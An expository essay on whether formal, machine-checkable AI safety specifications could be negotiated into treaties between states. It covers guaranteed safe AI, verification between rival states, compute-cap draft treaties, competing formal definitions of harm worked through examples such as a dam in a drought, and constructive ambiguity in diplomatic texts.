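# Negotiating formal safety specifications as treaty text between states

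## What a formal safety specification is, and why one might go into a treaty

A formal specification is a statement in logic or mathematics precise enough for a machine to check whether a system satisfies it. Engineers already write them for aircraft controllers, drones and medical-device software. A formal safety specification for artificial intelligence (AI) defines which effects of an AI system are acceptable, so that a developer can offer a proof of compliance and anyone else can check the proof with a program.

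Some AI researchers hope that states could build agreements on proofs of this kind, because a government that distrusts its rival could still check the rival's proof. The governments would first have to agree on what the proof must show, and states usually make binding agreements by treaty. No known treaty contains a general safety specification for AI. The evidence on how such a negotiation would go comes from proposals, formal theory, and older treaties that rely on formulas, models or software.

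### A one-line specification

Suppose a chemical plant has a tank that may burst above 8 bar, and a computer switches the pump that fills it. In words, the requirement is that the pressure must never exceed 8 bar. In temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time, it takes one line:

G (p ≤ 8)

Here p is the pressure in bar, and G (for "globally") means "at every moment from now on".

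To prove that a particular controller meets this requirement, an engineer needs some assumptions about the tank, for example that the pump raises the pressure by at most 0.2 bar per second and that the pressure never rises while the pump is off. Suppose the pressure starts at or below 7.7 bar, and the controller takes a reading every second and keeps the pump off for the next second whenever the reading is 7.5 bar or more. If the reading is under 7.5 bar, another second of pumping leaves the pressure under 7.7 bar. If the reading is 7.5 bar or more, the pump is off and the pressure does not rise. Either way, the pressure stays at or below 7.7 bar during that second, and the same argument covers every later second. The pressure therefore never reaches 8 bar, and a computer can check each step of the proof.

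The proof no longer applies if its assumptions are false, for instance if someone lights a fire under the tank. The formula also covers only p, so a controller that kept the pressure down by venting toxic gas over the neighbouring town would satisfy it.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposed extending this way of working from tanks to advanced AI. The paper calls this family of designs guaranteed safe AI, and each design has three parts. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's outputs affect the world. The safety specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier checks whether the system meets the specification, given the world model, and issues a certificate, which is either a proof or a bound on the probability of failure. For the tank, the assumptions about the pump are the world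 model, the line of logic is the specification, and the second-by-second argument is the certificate.

They argue that this is worth the trouble because testing cannot rule out failures the testers did not find. They note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before releasing it, yet users got around its safety precautions within a day.

In the formal definition, π is the system's policy (the function that picks its actions from what it has observed so far), m is the world model, and the specification is a function ψ that assigns each pair (π, m) a number between 0 and 1. The verifier computes or estimates ψ(π, m), and the system counts as guaranteed safe if the result falls in "some permissible set". For the tank, ψ could be the probability that the pressure passes 8 bar within a year, and the permissible set could be everything below one in a million. The one-in-a-million limit is a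 decision about how much risk people should bear, not the result of a theorem, and in a treaty the states would have to make that decision together.

### How a treaty text binds

A treaty binds only the states that consent to it. Governments usually sign first and ratify later, often after a vote in parliament. Drafters tend to put general duties in numbered articles and put lists, measurements and procedures in annexes, which the parties can often revise more easily. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the companion website to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on the dangers of superintelligence, follows this pattern. It leaves the exact definition of an AI chip to an annex, and a conference of all the parties adopts and revises the annexes. A formal specification, which could run to many pages of logic, would almost certainly go into an annex.

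Lawyers read a treaty containing a formal specification under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 agreement on the general rules for treaties. Article 31 requires them to interpret a treaty in good faith, giving its terms their ordinary meaning in context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose. The context includes the preamble and annexes. A term can also have a special meaning if the parties intended one, so Article 31 does not prevent a treaty from using a symbol like G.

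A verifier, however, cannot interpret a clause in good faith. If a treaty contained the tank formula and a party moved its pressure gauge to a spot where the reading is always low, a tribunal applying Article 31 could look at the purpose of the clause and find a breach. But a verifier whose world model equates p with the gauge reading would still issue the certificate.

Legal theorists distinguish rules from standards. A rule fixes in advance what is forbidden, while a standard, such as "unreasonable risk", leaves that decision to whoever applies it. Treaties mix the two freely, but a formal specification consists entirely of rules.

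### Which specifications states could sign

Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of specifying safety on a scale from 0 to 7, by how much safety each would give if it worked.

| Level | Form of the specification |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 1 | A pool of human judges rates the system by intuition and preference |
| 2 | A text in natural language, which a black-box AI system interprets |
| 3 | Hand-written formal specifications of limited properties that are fairly easy to formalise |
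| 4 | Logic at the top level, with neural networks supplying the meaning of some human concepts |
| 5 | A formal specification assembled from parts that AI systems write and humans audit |
| 6 | Hand-written formal specifications of comprehensive properties, which take great effort to express |
| 7 | A complete encoding of everything humans might want, in all contexts |

The scale sorts the options for a treaty quite well, although it was not made for treaties. Level 1 describes a panel, which a treaty could set up without a formal specification. At Level 2, the text is ordinary prose that would look familiar to any diplomat, but an AI system that nobody can inspect would interpret it, a task that Article 31 assigns to the parties and their tribunals.

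Level 3 is the best fit for a treaty in the near term. Dalrymple and colleagues list some candidates that need no elaborate world model, including DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, and AI hardware that provably stops working outside a set area or after a set time. In each case, an inspector can find the physical device, and the required property would fit in a short annex. One of their longer examples is a data centre management system whose specification includes legal limits on computing power, so a formal specification could also serve an otherwise conventional AI treaty.

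Level 4 relies on learned predicates, terms whose meaning comes from a trained neural network instead of a written definition. A treaty could include one by attaching the network's parameters as an annex, but the parties would then be agreeing to billions of numbers that their lawyers could not interpret. Level 5 looks more promising, provided each state has its own auditors instead of having to rely on the state whose AI system wrote the specification's parts.

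A treaty about the safety of AI systems in general would need something like Level 6, and the paper's chatbot example illustrates how far off that is. If the requirement is that a chatbot never gives harmful advice, the world model would have to contain the many facts that determine whether advice turns out to be harmful, and people disagree about what counts as harm in borderline cases. Level 7 requires an encoding of all human wants, which no group of states is going to negotiate.

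So the specifications that states could sign soonest cover the least. Whether they are worth a treaty depends on the device, but a provable block on synthesising a dangerous pathogen is plausibly worth one.

### Certificates between states that distrust each other

In defining guaranteed safe AI, Dalrymple and colleagues say that the specification should encode a society's criteria for acceptable risk, ideally settled through collective deliberation. They also argue that parties that barely trust each other can still coordinate, because all of them can inspect the specification and check the certificate. They compare this to several nuclear treaties, which states ratified in significant part because each side could verify that the others were not diverting nuclear activities to military ends.

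They assert both claims without testing them. The second is better supported, at least on the technical side. Finding a proof may take enormous effort, but a program of a few hundred lines can check one. Every government could write its own checker and run it on its own computers, without having to trust whoever found the proof. The political premise also has some support. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, likewise hold that states may be much more likely to agree on rules they can reliably verify.

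The nuclear analogy is weaker than it looks, because a nuclear inspector checks a fact about the site itself, while a certificate establishes a theorem about a mathematical object. The other side still has to be convinced that this object is the AI system running in the rival's data centre. Nora Ammann, who directs a British research programme on these methods, raises this problem in her programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026). She writes that a party that did not produce the proof needs good reason to believe that it concerns the system in question and no other. She adds that some parties will want to prove compliance without exposing sensitive information, and that existing cryptographic methods need further work to do this at the required scale. These difficulties would be extreme between two rival military powers.

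Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, reach a similar view from an arms-control perspective. They think provably safe AI could help states agree on how their systems behave, but only with extra assurance about how each developer trained its model and whether the deployed model is the trained one. That assurance would have to come from inspectors, secure chips or monitored data centres. A certificate removes the need to trust the prover's reasoning, but much of the older verification problem remains. The certificate is also useful to the parties only if they accept the same specification and the same world model.

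### What the draft treaties limit instead

Most draft AI treaties avoid all this by limiting things that can be counted. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed the proposals made since 2023 and found that most regulate AI models by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The proposed thresholds run from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP). Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and greater capability can bring more risk. Compute also depends on physical chips from a concentrated supply chain, which makes it much easier to monitor than a model's behaviour.

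*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) would ban AI systems above 10²⁴ FLOP and make regulation mandatory above 10²¹ FLOP. In the treaty text, Miotti calls these thresholds "imperfect proxies" and has the parties review them at least once a year. The If Anyone Builds It draft would also ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, along with further training above 10²³ FLOP on an existing model.

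That second draft moves from a standard to a rule within a single article. It defines artificial superintelligence as any AI with enough superhuman cognitive ability to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could apply that definition to a machine in time, so the next clause presumes that any unauthorised development above the compute limits is aimed at superintelligence. From there on, the treaty can use numerical limits.

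*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) gives the reason that the number of operations is "relatively easy to define and measure". Even so, drafts define it differently. Miotti's draft defines FLOP as operations on 32-bit numbers, while the *If Anyone Builds It* draft counts either the equivalent in 16-bit operations or the total in whatever format the developer used, whichever is higher. Read literally, Miotti's definition gives a training run done entirely in 16-bit arithmetic a total of zero FLOP. Miotti surely didn't mean that, and a tribunal reading the treaty in good faith would have a strong case for saying so, but a program that enforced the definition as written would let the run through. Since two drafts with much the same purpose differ this much over how to count arithmetic, defining harm will not be easy.

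Scher and Thiergart say states might ideally restrict dangerous development by requiring international approval of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe. They judge the field's understanding of AI safety too undeveloped for that, so they too use training compute as a stand-in. Their report also has one of the few published estimates of how long provably safe AI would take to design and implement. They rate its feasibility as medium and estimate 3 to 15 years, which from November 2024 means between late 2027 and late 2039. By comparison, they estimate that a registry of AI chips would take less than a year.

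The estimate deserves little weight. It assumes political will on the scale of the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. Scher and Thiergart call their assumptions very optimistic and say they have low confidence in most of their figures. The estimate also predates two years of fast progress in AI, which may have shortened the technical part of the work.

A treaty could both cap compute and make use of safety proofs. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) assumes a compute cap and considers what conditions should allow the parties to raise it. One possible condition is progress on AI that has provable guarantees and is useful enough to deliver a good share of the economic benefit of unrestricted AI. Finke notes that many developers treat provably safe AI as intractable, and does not favour this condition over the others. Finke recommends keeping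 the cap for five years while a new organisation works out the conditions. States could then sign the treaty first and negotiate a formal specification later, if they wanted one. This seems more realistic than including a safety specification in an annex to the founding treaty.

### Where the research stands

The largest public test of the idea that has also sought international support is Safeguarded AI, a programme run by the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder. ARIA published the programme's first thesis in early 2024, with Dalrymple as director. The programme aimed to show that frontier AI could do useful work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. It also aimed to build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through a "gatekeeper", a system that verifies outputs before they take effect.

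In November 2025, shortly before applications closed, ARIA stopped selecting a dedicated team to build specialised AI for the task and widened the programme's work on open-source tools for modelling and proof. In an interview in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general-purpose models had improved faster than expected, so paying such a team was less worthwhile.

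Ammann's second thesis confirms the shift, with £18 million moved from machine learning to the tools. More importantly for treaties, it reports that timely international consensus on gatekeepers had become less likely and that the programme had turned to making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. The research effort closest to the idea of an internationally agreed specification therefore no longer relies on international agreement, at least on the timescale relevant to its work.

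Part of the original political question remains in a strand that ARIA calls sociotechnical integration. This strand covers how groups with different interests can deliberate over acceptable risks and safety specifications, and how "quantitative bargaining solutions" could combine their preferences, including when information about those preferences is incomplete. The thesis presents these as open problems. It refers to stakeholders and affected publics, and a method that works for the users of a power grid may not work for governments, which can leave the negotiations.

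Ammann cites work on AI systems that solve olympiad-level problems with formal proofs, written in languages such as Lean that let a computer check every step. As proofs become easier to produce, choosing what to prove is becoming the harder part. Ammann expects that as machines also take over the proving in safety work, trust will come to depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people will still have to examine themselves. Mathematicians working on a famous conjecture start from a statement that everyone in the field accepts, but states negotiating a safety specification would first have to write one.

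## Why states would disagree about what counts as harm

Dalrymple and colleagues would like to verify, among other requirements, that an AI system never takes an action that may plausibly cause harm to a human. They point out that this becomes a well-defined specification once someone supplies formal definitions of harm and causation. Researchers have proposed both, but the proposed definitions of harm give different results in quite simple cases. They also depend on a default, the level of welfare or course of events against which an outcome counts as a harm. Philosophers can choose a new default for every example, but states would have to agree on one before anyone could prove that a system meets the specification.

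### Three definitions

Most of the philosophical literature starts from the counterfactual comparative account. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) describes it as the most widely accepted definition of harm. On this account, an action harms a person overall if and only if she would have been better off, on balance, without it. In symbols, harm means that the action x led to the outcome o, some alternative x′ would have led to o′, and u(o) < u(o′), where the utility u measures how good an outcome is for her.

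Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, add a default and a more careful notion of causation. They work with a causal model, which is a list of variables with equations for how each depends on the others. One variable is the outcome for the person, and the model also contains her utility function u and a default utility d. An action x with the outcome o harms her if, for some alternative action x′, two conditions hold:

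- H1: u(o) < d. The outcome is worse for her than the default.
- H2: Doing x rather than x′ caused o rather than some other outcome o′, and u(o) < u(o′).

The action strictly harms her if a third condition also holds:

- H3: u(o) ≤ u(o″), where o″ is the outcome that x′ would really have produced.

Under H2, an action x "caused" an outcome if both happened, the outcome would have been o′ had x′ replaced x while some set of other variables kept their actual values, and x includes nothing irrelevant. If the set of fixed variables is empty, this is the but-for test used in law, under which an action is a cause if the outcome would have been different without it.

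Their example of a self-driving car shows why o′ and o″ can differ. The car swerves into a safety fence to avoid a stationary vehicle, mildly injuring Bob, the driver. If we remove the swerve but hold fixed that the car never hit the other vehicle, Bob is unhurt, so H2 holds. H1 also holds if the default is that Bob is uninjured. But without the swerve, the car would in fact have hit the vehicle and injured Bob much more severely, so H3 fails. The car therefore harmed Bob but did not strictly harm him, and the manufacturer can argue that the harm was justified.

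Richens and colleagues use a default action instead of a default utility. They define the harm of an action a, taken in circumstances x and followed by the outcome y, as

h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y_ā = y* | a, x, y) · max{0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)}

Here ā is the default action and y* is an outcome it might have led to. The sum runs over all such outcomes and becomes an integral when outcomes are continuous. P is the probability of y* under the default action, given everything known about what actually happened. The "max" keeps only the cases in which the default would have left the person better off. A matching formula for benefit covers the cases in which the default would have left her worse off.

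In one example, a disease kills half of those who go untreated. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom then die. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both have a recovery rate of 80%, yet doctors systematically prefer Treatment 1. If harm is measured against no treatment and only survival counts, Treatment 1 has an expected harm of 0, because everyone who dies after it would have died anyway. Treatment 2 has an expected harm of 0.1, because it kills 20% of patients, half of whom would have recovered without it.

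In *Quantifying Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) calculate the harm as 16% for Treatment 1 and 20% for Treatment 2. They take being cured as the default and compare each treatment with every alternative, including the other treatment. Of the 20% of patients who die after Treatment 1, four-fifths would have survived on Treatment 2, which gives 16%. Treatment 2 directly causes every death that follows it, which gives 20%.

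Each team objects to the other's default. Beckers and colleagues point out that if the default is no treatment, a hospital that treats nobody harms nobody. Richens and colleagues reply that medicine normally measures a drug's harms against a placebo, and that comparing each patient's outcome with the best possible treatment classifies a less effective drug as harmful. Neither team made an arithmetic mistake or has anything at stake in the imaginary disease, yet they could not agree on a default.

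### Pre-emption and failure to benefit

*A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm* (Klocksiem 2012) lists five serious objections to the counterfactual account, two of which matter most for a treaty.

The first is pre-emption. In Bradley's standard example, Batman dies of a heart attack, and a millisecond later a flaming cannonball hits his body. The cannonball would have killed him anyway, so the heart attack did not make him worse off, and the counterfactual account implies that it did him no harm. Similarly, suppose one state's AI system shuts down a neighbour's power grid a minute before a third state's system would have done so. The neighbour would have lost power either way, so on this account the first system did no harm.

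Immerman reports in *The Worse Than Nothing Account of Harm and the Preemption Problem* that this problem has led some philosophers to suggest abandoning the notion of harm, but he defends a revised version of the account. Beckers and colleagues solve the problem with their definition of causation, which lets us hold fixed the fact that the third state's attack never cut the power. Removing the first attack then leaves the lights on, so the first attack caused the blackout.

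Richens and colleagues instead count only the effects that travel along chosen causal paths. For the blackout, one would ignore the effect that the first attack had on the third state's behaviour. But they show that the right choice of path depends on the case. In one of their examples, a thief steals $1 from Bob and so prevents a better thief from stealing $2. In another, someone shoots Bob dead to save him from death by torture. Most people would say that the thief harmed Bob and, arguably, that the shooter did not. Yet the two cases have the same equations and differ only in the labels on the variables.

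A formula based only on the equations has to classify both cases the same way, so a treaty would also have to specify which paths count in which kinds of situation. Beckers and colleagues reasonably object that choosing paths gives the modeller too much freedom to tailor the result. Their own definition avoids the choice, but Richens and colleagues have a counterexample to it. A soldier is drowning, and his officer decides not to swim out to him. One enemy sniper would have shot the soldier if the officer had tried, and another shoots him because the officer does not try. The soldier would have died either way. But if we hold fixed the fact that the first sniper did not fire, a rescue would have succeeded, so the definition implies that the officer harmed him.

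The second objection is that the counterfactual account counts some failures to benefit people as harming them. Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so the account implies that Batman harmed him, which seems wrong. Klocksiem has since proposed that defenders of the account distinguish between there being a harm and someone having done harm. In *Doing Harm*, Carlson, Johansson and Risberg raise three sets of problems for that reply.

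A default deals with the case more simply. If Robin had no reason to expect the clubs, the default is that he has none, so H1 fails and there is no harm. If he has been Batman's caddy for years and got a new set every season, the default is plausibly that he gets the clubs, and Batman has harmed him. Beckers and colleagues similarly argue that a customer who leaves no tip harms the waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in European countries where nobody expects one.

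The tip example works because each country has a settled custom, but states have few such customs about AI. If a government's AI system discovers a vaccine and the government keeps it for its own citizens, has the government harmed everyone else or only failed to benefit them? Poorer countries and that government would probably give different answers, and negotiators have to choose one for the formal text.

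### A dam in a drought

Suppose an AI system runs a dam in an upstream state during a drought, and the downstream state receives 80 units of water. In past years it received 100. Without the dam, it would have received 60 in the same drought. The system could have released enough water to give it 95. For simplicity, let the downstream state's utility equal the number of units it receives.

With a default of 100, H1 holds because 80 is less than 100. H2 holds because the system's choice caused the downstream state to receive 80 rather than 95. H3 also holds, so this is strict harm. With a default of 60, H1 fails and the system harmed nobody. If the two states use different defaults, they can agree on every measurement and prediction and still disagree about whether the system complied.

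Beckers and colleagues also give a formula for the amount of harm. The harm relative to a given alternative is max(0, min(d, u(o′)) − u(o)), and the total harm is the largest of these values across all alternatives. Richens and colleagues' formula gives the figures for default actions.

| Treaty text | Compared with | Result for the downstream state |
|---|---|---|
| Default utility of 100 (past deliveries) | 95, the most the system could deliver | Harm of 15 |
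| Default utility of 90 (a compromise) | 90 | Harm of 10 |
| Default utility of 60 (the river without a dam) | 60 | No harm |
| Default action: release as much as possible | 95 | Harm of 15 |
| Default action: let the river run as if there were no dam | 60 | Benefit of 20 |

The upstream state would want a default of 60 units, so that any water above that would count as a favour. The downstream state would want 100, because its farms and cities grew up relying on that amount. Hydrologists cannot settle the dispute, because neither figure rests on a mistake about the river. The two governments would really be negotiating the default, because it decides whether harm has occurred.

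The choice of formula also affects how much harm the downstream state can claim. Even with a default of 100, the harm is only 15. No decision by the system could have delivered the last five units, so the formula attributes their loss to the drought. If the treaty used a default action instead, the downstream state could not express its claim at all, because no available action delivers 100. Before they negotiate the number, the states could therefore argue over whether the default should be a level of welfare or a course of action.

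The list of alternatives matters as much. Suppose the upstream state's engineers build a model in which the system has only two options, its actual schedule (80) and letting the river run (60). No available outcome is then better than the actual one, so H2 is not met and the system harmed nobody, even with a default of 100. The same issue arises with the self-driving car, which in the manufacturer's model can only do nothing or hit the fence. Bob insists on a third option, alerting him so that he can steer around the vehicle. If he is right about his driving, adding that option makes the harm strict. Beckers and colleagues say their analysis is meant to state precisely where this kind of conflict lies, not to resolve it. That precision is useful to negotiators, but each side can also use it to find the exact line of the annex to dispute.

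Recent philosophical work on harm may not make agreement easier. *The Question-Centered Account of Harm and Benefit* argues that the counterfactual account goes wrong because it evaluates every act by the same criterion, when only some alternatives are relevant to the question a situation raises. This may well be right, but states would need to agree on a list of relevant alternatives to base a treaty on it.

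### The other blanks in the text

Releasing 95 units might also take water from farmers upstream, but the formulas above apply to only one party at a time. To weigh the farmers against the downstream state, negotiators would have to settle several more questions in the text.

A treaty that defines harm would have to settle whose welfare counts and who decides what that welfare is. Beckers and colleagues usually use the affected person's own utility function, but they allow exceptions. For example, one might use the parent's utility function to decide whether refusing a child ice cream harms the child. Governments tend to claim a similar authority over their citizens. If the treaty accepted that claim, it would not include the utility functions of minorities who disagree with their government about what is good for them. The treaty would also need a discount rate for the welfare of future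 generations.

Negotiators would also have to choose which interests the utility function includes. The two-treatment example counts only survival, which is reasonable for a deadly disease but not for most of what AI systems do. De Villiers-Botha's *Harm* traces the problems of both pre-emption and failure to benefit to hidden assumptions about well-being. If that is right, negotiators could not define harm first and list the interests later.

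States would also have to agree on how to add up harms to many people. The obvious method is to sum them, but the philosopher Alastair Norcross gives examples where this conflicts with common moral judgments. Most people think one premature death is worse than any number of moderate headaches, yet if a headache has any positive harm, enough headaches will outweigh a death. Beckers and colleagues suggest adding a penalty, α, whenever the average harm to a listed group exceeds the average harm to everyone by more than a margin, β. This addresses policies that concentrate all the harm on a few people, but it requires states to agree on α, β and the list of groups. Agreeing on the list would be difficult because a government that denies a minority is oppressed is unlikely to include that minority.

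The text also needs to set a tolerable probability of harm, like the one-in-a-million limit for the tank. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a societal risk curve, which sets how many events of each size society will accept per year. People's attitudes to small risks are too inconsistent to derive such a curve from. In an example from Beckers and colleagues, driving at 80% of the speed limit cuts the chance of a fatal accident from one in a million to one in two million, but most people still prefer to drive at the limit. People also worry much more about a risk of the same size if it comes from something unfamiliar, such as poisonous gas. A function that raises or lowers each probability before it is multiplied by the harm can represent these attitudes, but two countries with different experiences of, say, nuclear accidents would want different functions.

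Finally, the states would have to decide how much benefit justifies a given harm. Richens and colleagues subtract λ times the harm from the utility, where λ is the decision-maker's aversion to causing harm. They tested this on a model of the drug aripiprazole fitted to clinical trial data. The best dose was 19.3 mg a day at λ = 0 and 17.3 mg at λ = 100. They found that a lower dose could cut the expected harm by 90% while giving up only 2% of the drug's effect. When the trade-off is that favourable, states could disagree a lot about λ and still choose similar policies. Nobody has shown that trade-offs are this favourable for AI systems in general.

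### Which dangers governments recognise

Governments already disagree about which interests AI can damage. China's national standard on basic security requirements for generative AI services, in force since November 2025, begins its list of risks with content that violates "core socialist values", such as incitement to subvert state power. The American government's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, proposes evaluating Chinese models for alignment with Communist Party talking points and censorship. A model that refuses to criticise the Chinese government would be safe under the Chinese standard but suspect under the American plan, so a specification covering political speech could not satisfy both governments.

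The same American plan recommends removing references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the federal risk management framework for AI. In the same month, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI named harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks, alongside loss of control, cyber offence, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. Close allies can disagree too. In February 2025 the United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign the declaration of the AI Action Summit in Paris, which dozens of other countries, including France and China, signed. The British government objected that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not do enough on national security.

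American, Chinese and European documents all treat help with weapons of mass destruction as a danger. That makes it a much better starting point for a treaty than political speech, though states that agree on the danger could still be far from agreeing on a threshold.

### Two attempts to measure a contested harm

The laws of war prohibit weapons that cause "superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering" but do not define either term. In 1997 the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes and helps develop these laws, tried to make this standard measurable through its SIrUS project. Its doctors proposed medical criteria based on data on the war-wounded. One was whether a weapon killed more than 25% of its victims in the field or more than 5% of those who reached hospital. Others covered wound size, specific permanent disabilities, and injuries with no proven treatment.

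States objected, and the Red Cross withdrew the project in 2001. The main legal complaint was that the prohibition requires weighing suffering against military need, while the criteria measured only suffering. In the terms used above, the doctors had written a utility function that included the victims' suffering but omitted the military advantage that armies claim.

Climate negotiators had more success with an equally debatable metric. To add up emissions of different gases, they needed an exchange rate between them. The global warming potential of a gas is the warming effect of one tonne of it over a set period, divided by that of one tonne of carbon dioxide over the same period. Methane traps a lot of heat but breaks down in about a decade, so its global warming potential depends heavily on the period chosen. In the 2013 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, a tonne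 of methane counts as 28 tonnes of carbon dioxide over 100 years and 84 tonnes over 20 years.

The choice of time horizon is a value judgement, much like the default in the dam example, because it depends on how much one cares about warming in the next two decades compared with warming later on. The parties nevertheless chose 100 years for the Kyoto Protocol in 1997 and kept it for reporting under the Paris Agreement. Countries with large cattle herds do better under a long horizon, and Brazil has argued for a different metric that gives methane even less weight.

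The difference may be due to the purpose of each number. The SIrUS criteria would have helped decide whether particular weapons were lawful, including weapons that armies already owned. A warming potential doesn't prohibit anything. It converts tonnes of a gas into equivalent tonnes of carbon dioxide, and each country can take the conversion rate into account when it negotiates or chooses its target. A country that thinks methane is weighted too heavily can ask for a softer target instead of blocking the metric.

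The two proposals also came about differently. The climate parties needed some exchange rate between gases to set a single target for several of them, and they adopted one themselves, using figures from a panel that governments had set up. The Red Cross offered its thresholds to states that already had a vague rule and were fairly comfortable with it. Two cases are too few to show which of these differences mattered most.

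A safety specification would share the weaknesses of SIrUS, since its whole purpose is to determine whether a system may run. Negotiators might do better to agree first on a common unit of harm, use it only for reporting, and negotiate the limits later. They would still have to choose a default to define the unit, but less would depend on that choice at first.

### Would a short list of catastrophes be enough?

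States might only need to agree on a few outcomes that everyone wants to avoid, rather than on a general theory of harm. Dalrymple's deontic sufficiency hypothesis is a version of this idea. It holds that there is a set of features of possible futures, simple enough for humans to understand, that can be used to rule out existential catastrophe with high probability. Each feature has the value 0 if the future stays within some limit and a negative value if it does not. According to the hypothesis, keeping all of them near 0 would be enough to rule out catastrophe with that probability, and is feasible with accessible technology.

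The features would have to be stricter than "do not kill everyone" but could be far weaker than a full account of ethics. Dalrymple is optimistic partly because of work by Andrew Critch and Scott Garrabrant on formalising boundaries, such as the one between a living thing and its surroundings. He also argues that law has reduced bad behaviour by defining it with increasingly formal, clear-cut rules.

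The definition of harm partly supports the reply. If the downstream state received only 5 units of water, H1 would hold whether the default was 60, 90 or 100. The worse an outcome is, the fewer reasonable defaults lie below it, and practically none lie below human extinction. States that will never agree on whether 80 units counts as harm could therefore agree about 5 units, and a list limited to outcomes this bad would avoid most of the argument over defaults.

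But some defaults remain. Dalrymple would also like the formal property to secure a minimum of good things, such as enough resources for everyone to maintain at least their previous standard of living. That is a historical default, like the downstream state's 100 units. During an initial period after deployment, while the system is building large-scale infrastructure, he would score only the counterfactual impact of the system's own actions on the features. Calculating that impact requires assuming what would have happened without those actions, so the states would need to agree on a default there too.

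Governments may also disagree about which harms belong on the list. Many treat the survival of the state as an existential matter, and some treat the survival of the ruling party the same way. A strict rule against crossing boundaries would forbid much of what armies and intelligence agencies want AI for, while a rule with an exception for self-defence would revive arguments about who attacked first. A short list would also leave everything not on it unprotected from a system optimising hard for something else.

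The hypothesis remains a conjecture, and Dalrymple presented it as one. Even if it is true, it establishes only that a suitable set of features exists, not that rival governments would recognise it. It seems most convincing for narrow physical dangers, such as the synthesis of a listed pathogen, where governments' defaults hardly differ and they could skip most of the philosophical debate.

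## Deliberate ambiguity and bargaining over exact text

When governments disagree about harm, their diplomats can still reach an agreement by finding wording that each side can read in its own way. Diplomats call this constructive ambiguity, and a formal specification seems to rule it out. If states often agree only because the wording has more than one reading, and a formal specification has only one, then a treaty written in logic gives up a common way to reach agreement.

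The second premise is close to true by definition, because a machine can't check a text that has two meanings. The first premise needs evidence, and two well-known texts provide some.

### Territories and explosions

In November 1967, five months after the Six-Day War, the UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 242. The English version calls for the withdrawal of Israeli forces "from territories occupied in the recent conflict". The French version has "des territoires occupés", which most naturally means "from *the* occupied territories". Israel cites the English text to argue that it need not withdraw from all the territories. Arab governments argue that it must, based on the French text and a line in the preamble against acquiring territory by war.

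Someone writing this clause in logic would have to choose one meaning. "For every territory t that Israel occupied, Israel withdraws from t" is the Arab reading. "There is some territory t from which Israel withdraws" is far too weak, since leaving one village would satisfy it. The remaining option is a list or a map, and the governments had no agreed map. In July 1967, a General Assembly draft demanding withdrawal from all the territories had fallen short of the required two-thirds majority. Resolution 242 is not a treaty, but it supports the first premise well.

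The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 is a less clear case of deliberate ambiguity. It bans "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion" without defining a nuclear explosion. During the talks, the nuclear powers first favoured different thresholds, from a few pounds of TNT equivalent to hundreds of tonnes, then moved to a ban with no stated threshold. The American government later told the Senate that a definition would have been unnecessary and probably problematic, and relied instead on a shared understanding that the treaty allows no nuclear yield.

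Even "zero yield" isn't exact, because any lump of plutonium releases a little energy as its atoms split. The United States therefore draws the line at a self-sustaining chain reaction. Under this standard, an experiment is acceptable if k < 1, where k is the average number of further fissions each fission causes. A clause that required k < 1 everywhere would shut every nuclear power station, so a formal version would also need an exception for reactors, and probably another for laser fusion experiments.

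In 2019 and 2020, American officials said that Russia had carried out experiments that broke the zero-yield standard, and Russia denied it. A formal definition would have settled what Russia had agreed to, but not what happened underground at its test site, because monitoring stations can miss very small explosions. The treaty has never entered into force, but North Korea is the only country that has openly tested a nuclear weapon since 1998, so the undefined term has not made the norm against testing useless.

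### Does ambiguity only postpone the conflict?

Resolution 242 offers mixed evidence for the reply that states lose little by giving up ambiguity, because the conflict it postpones comes back later. Egypt and Israel took the resolution as the agreed basis for their peace talks in 1978, and by 1982 Israel had left the whole of Sinai. But the disputes over the West Bank and the Golan Heights remain unsettled after almost sixty years. Postponement can therefore give the parties a shared text to return to when conditions improve, but it can also leave them arguing permanently about what the text means.

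The reply is stronger for AI than for borders. If two governments each believe the other has accepted their reading, they may discover the mistake only after one side's system has acted on that side's reading. If the action is a cyberattack or the release of a pathogen, a later compromise would do little good. An agreement that exists only on paper could be worse than none if it leads one side to relax its precautions.

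With a formal specification, the parties could not postpone deciding what a term means. If they leave a predicate such as "explosion" undefined, the verifier cannot certify the first system submitted. The treaty's articles could still state the general duty in ordinary prose, with all the ambiguity the parties need, while an annex formalises only the part on which they agree. The certificate would then cover only that part.

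### Why exact text makes states bargain harder

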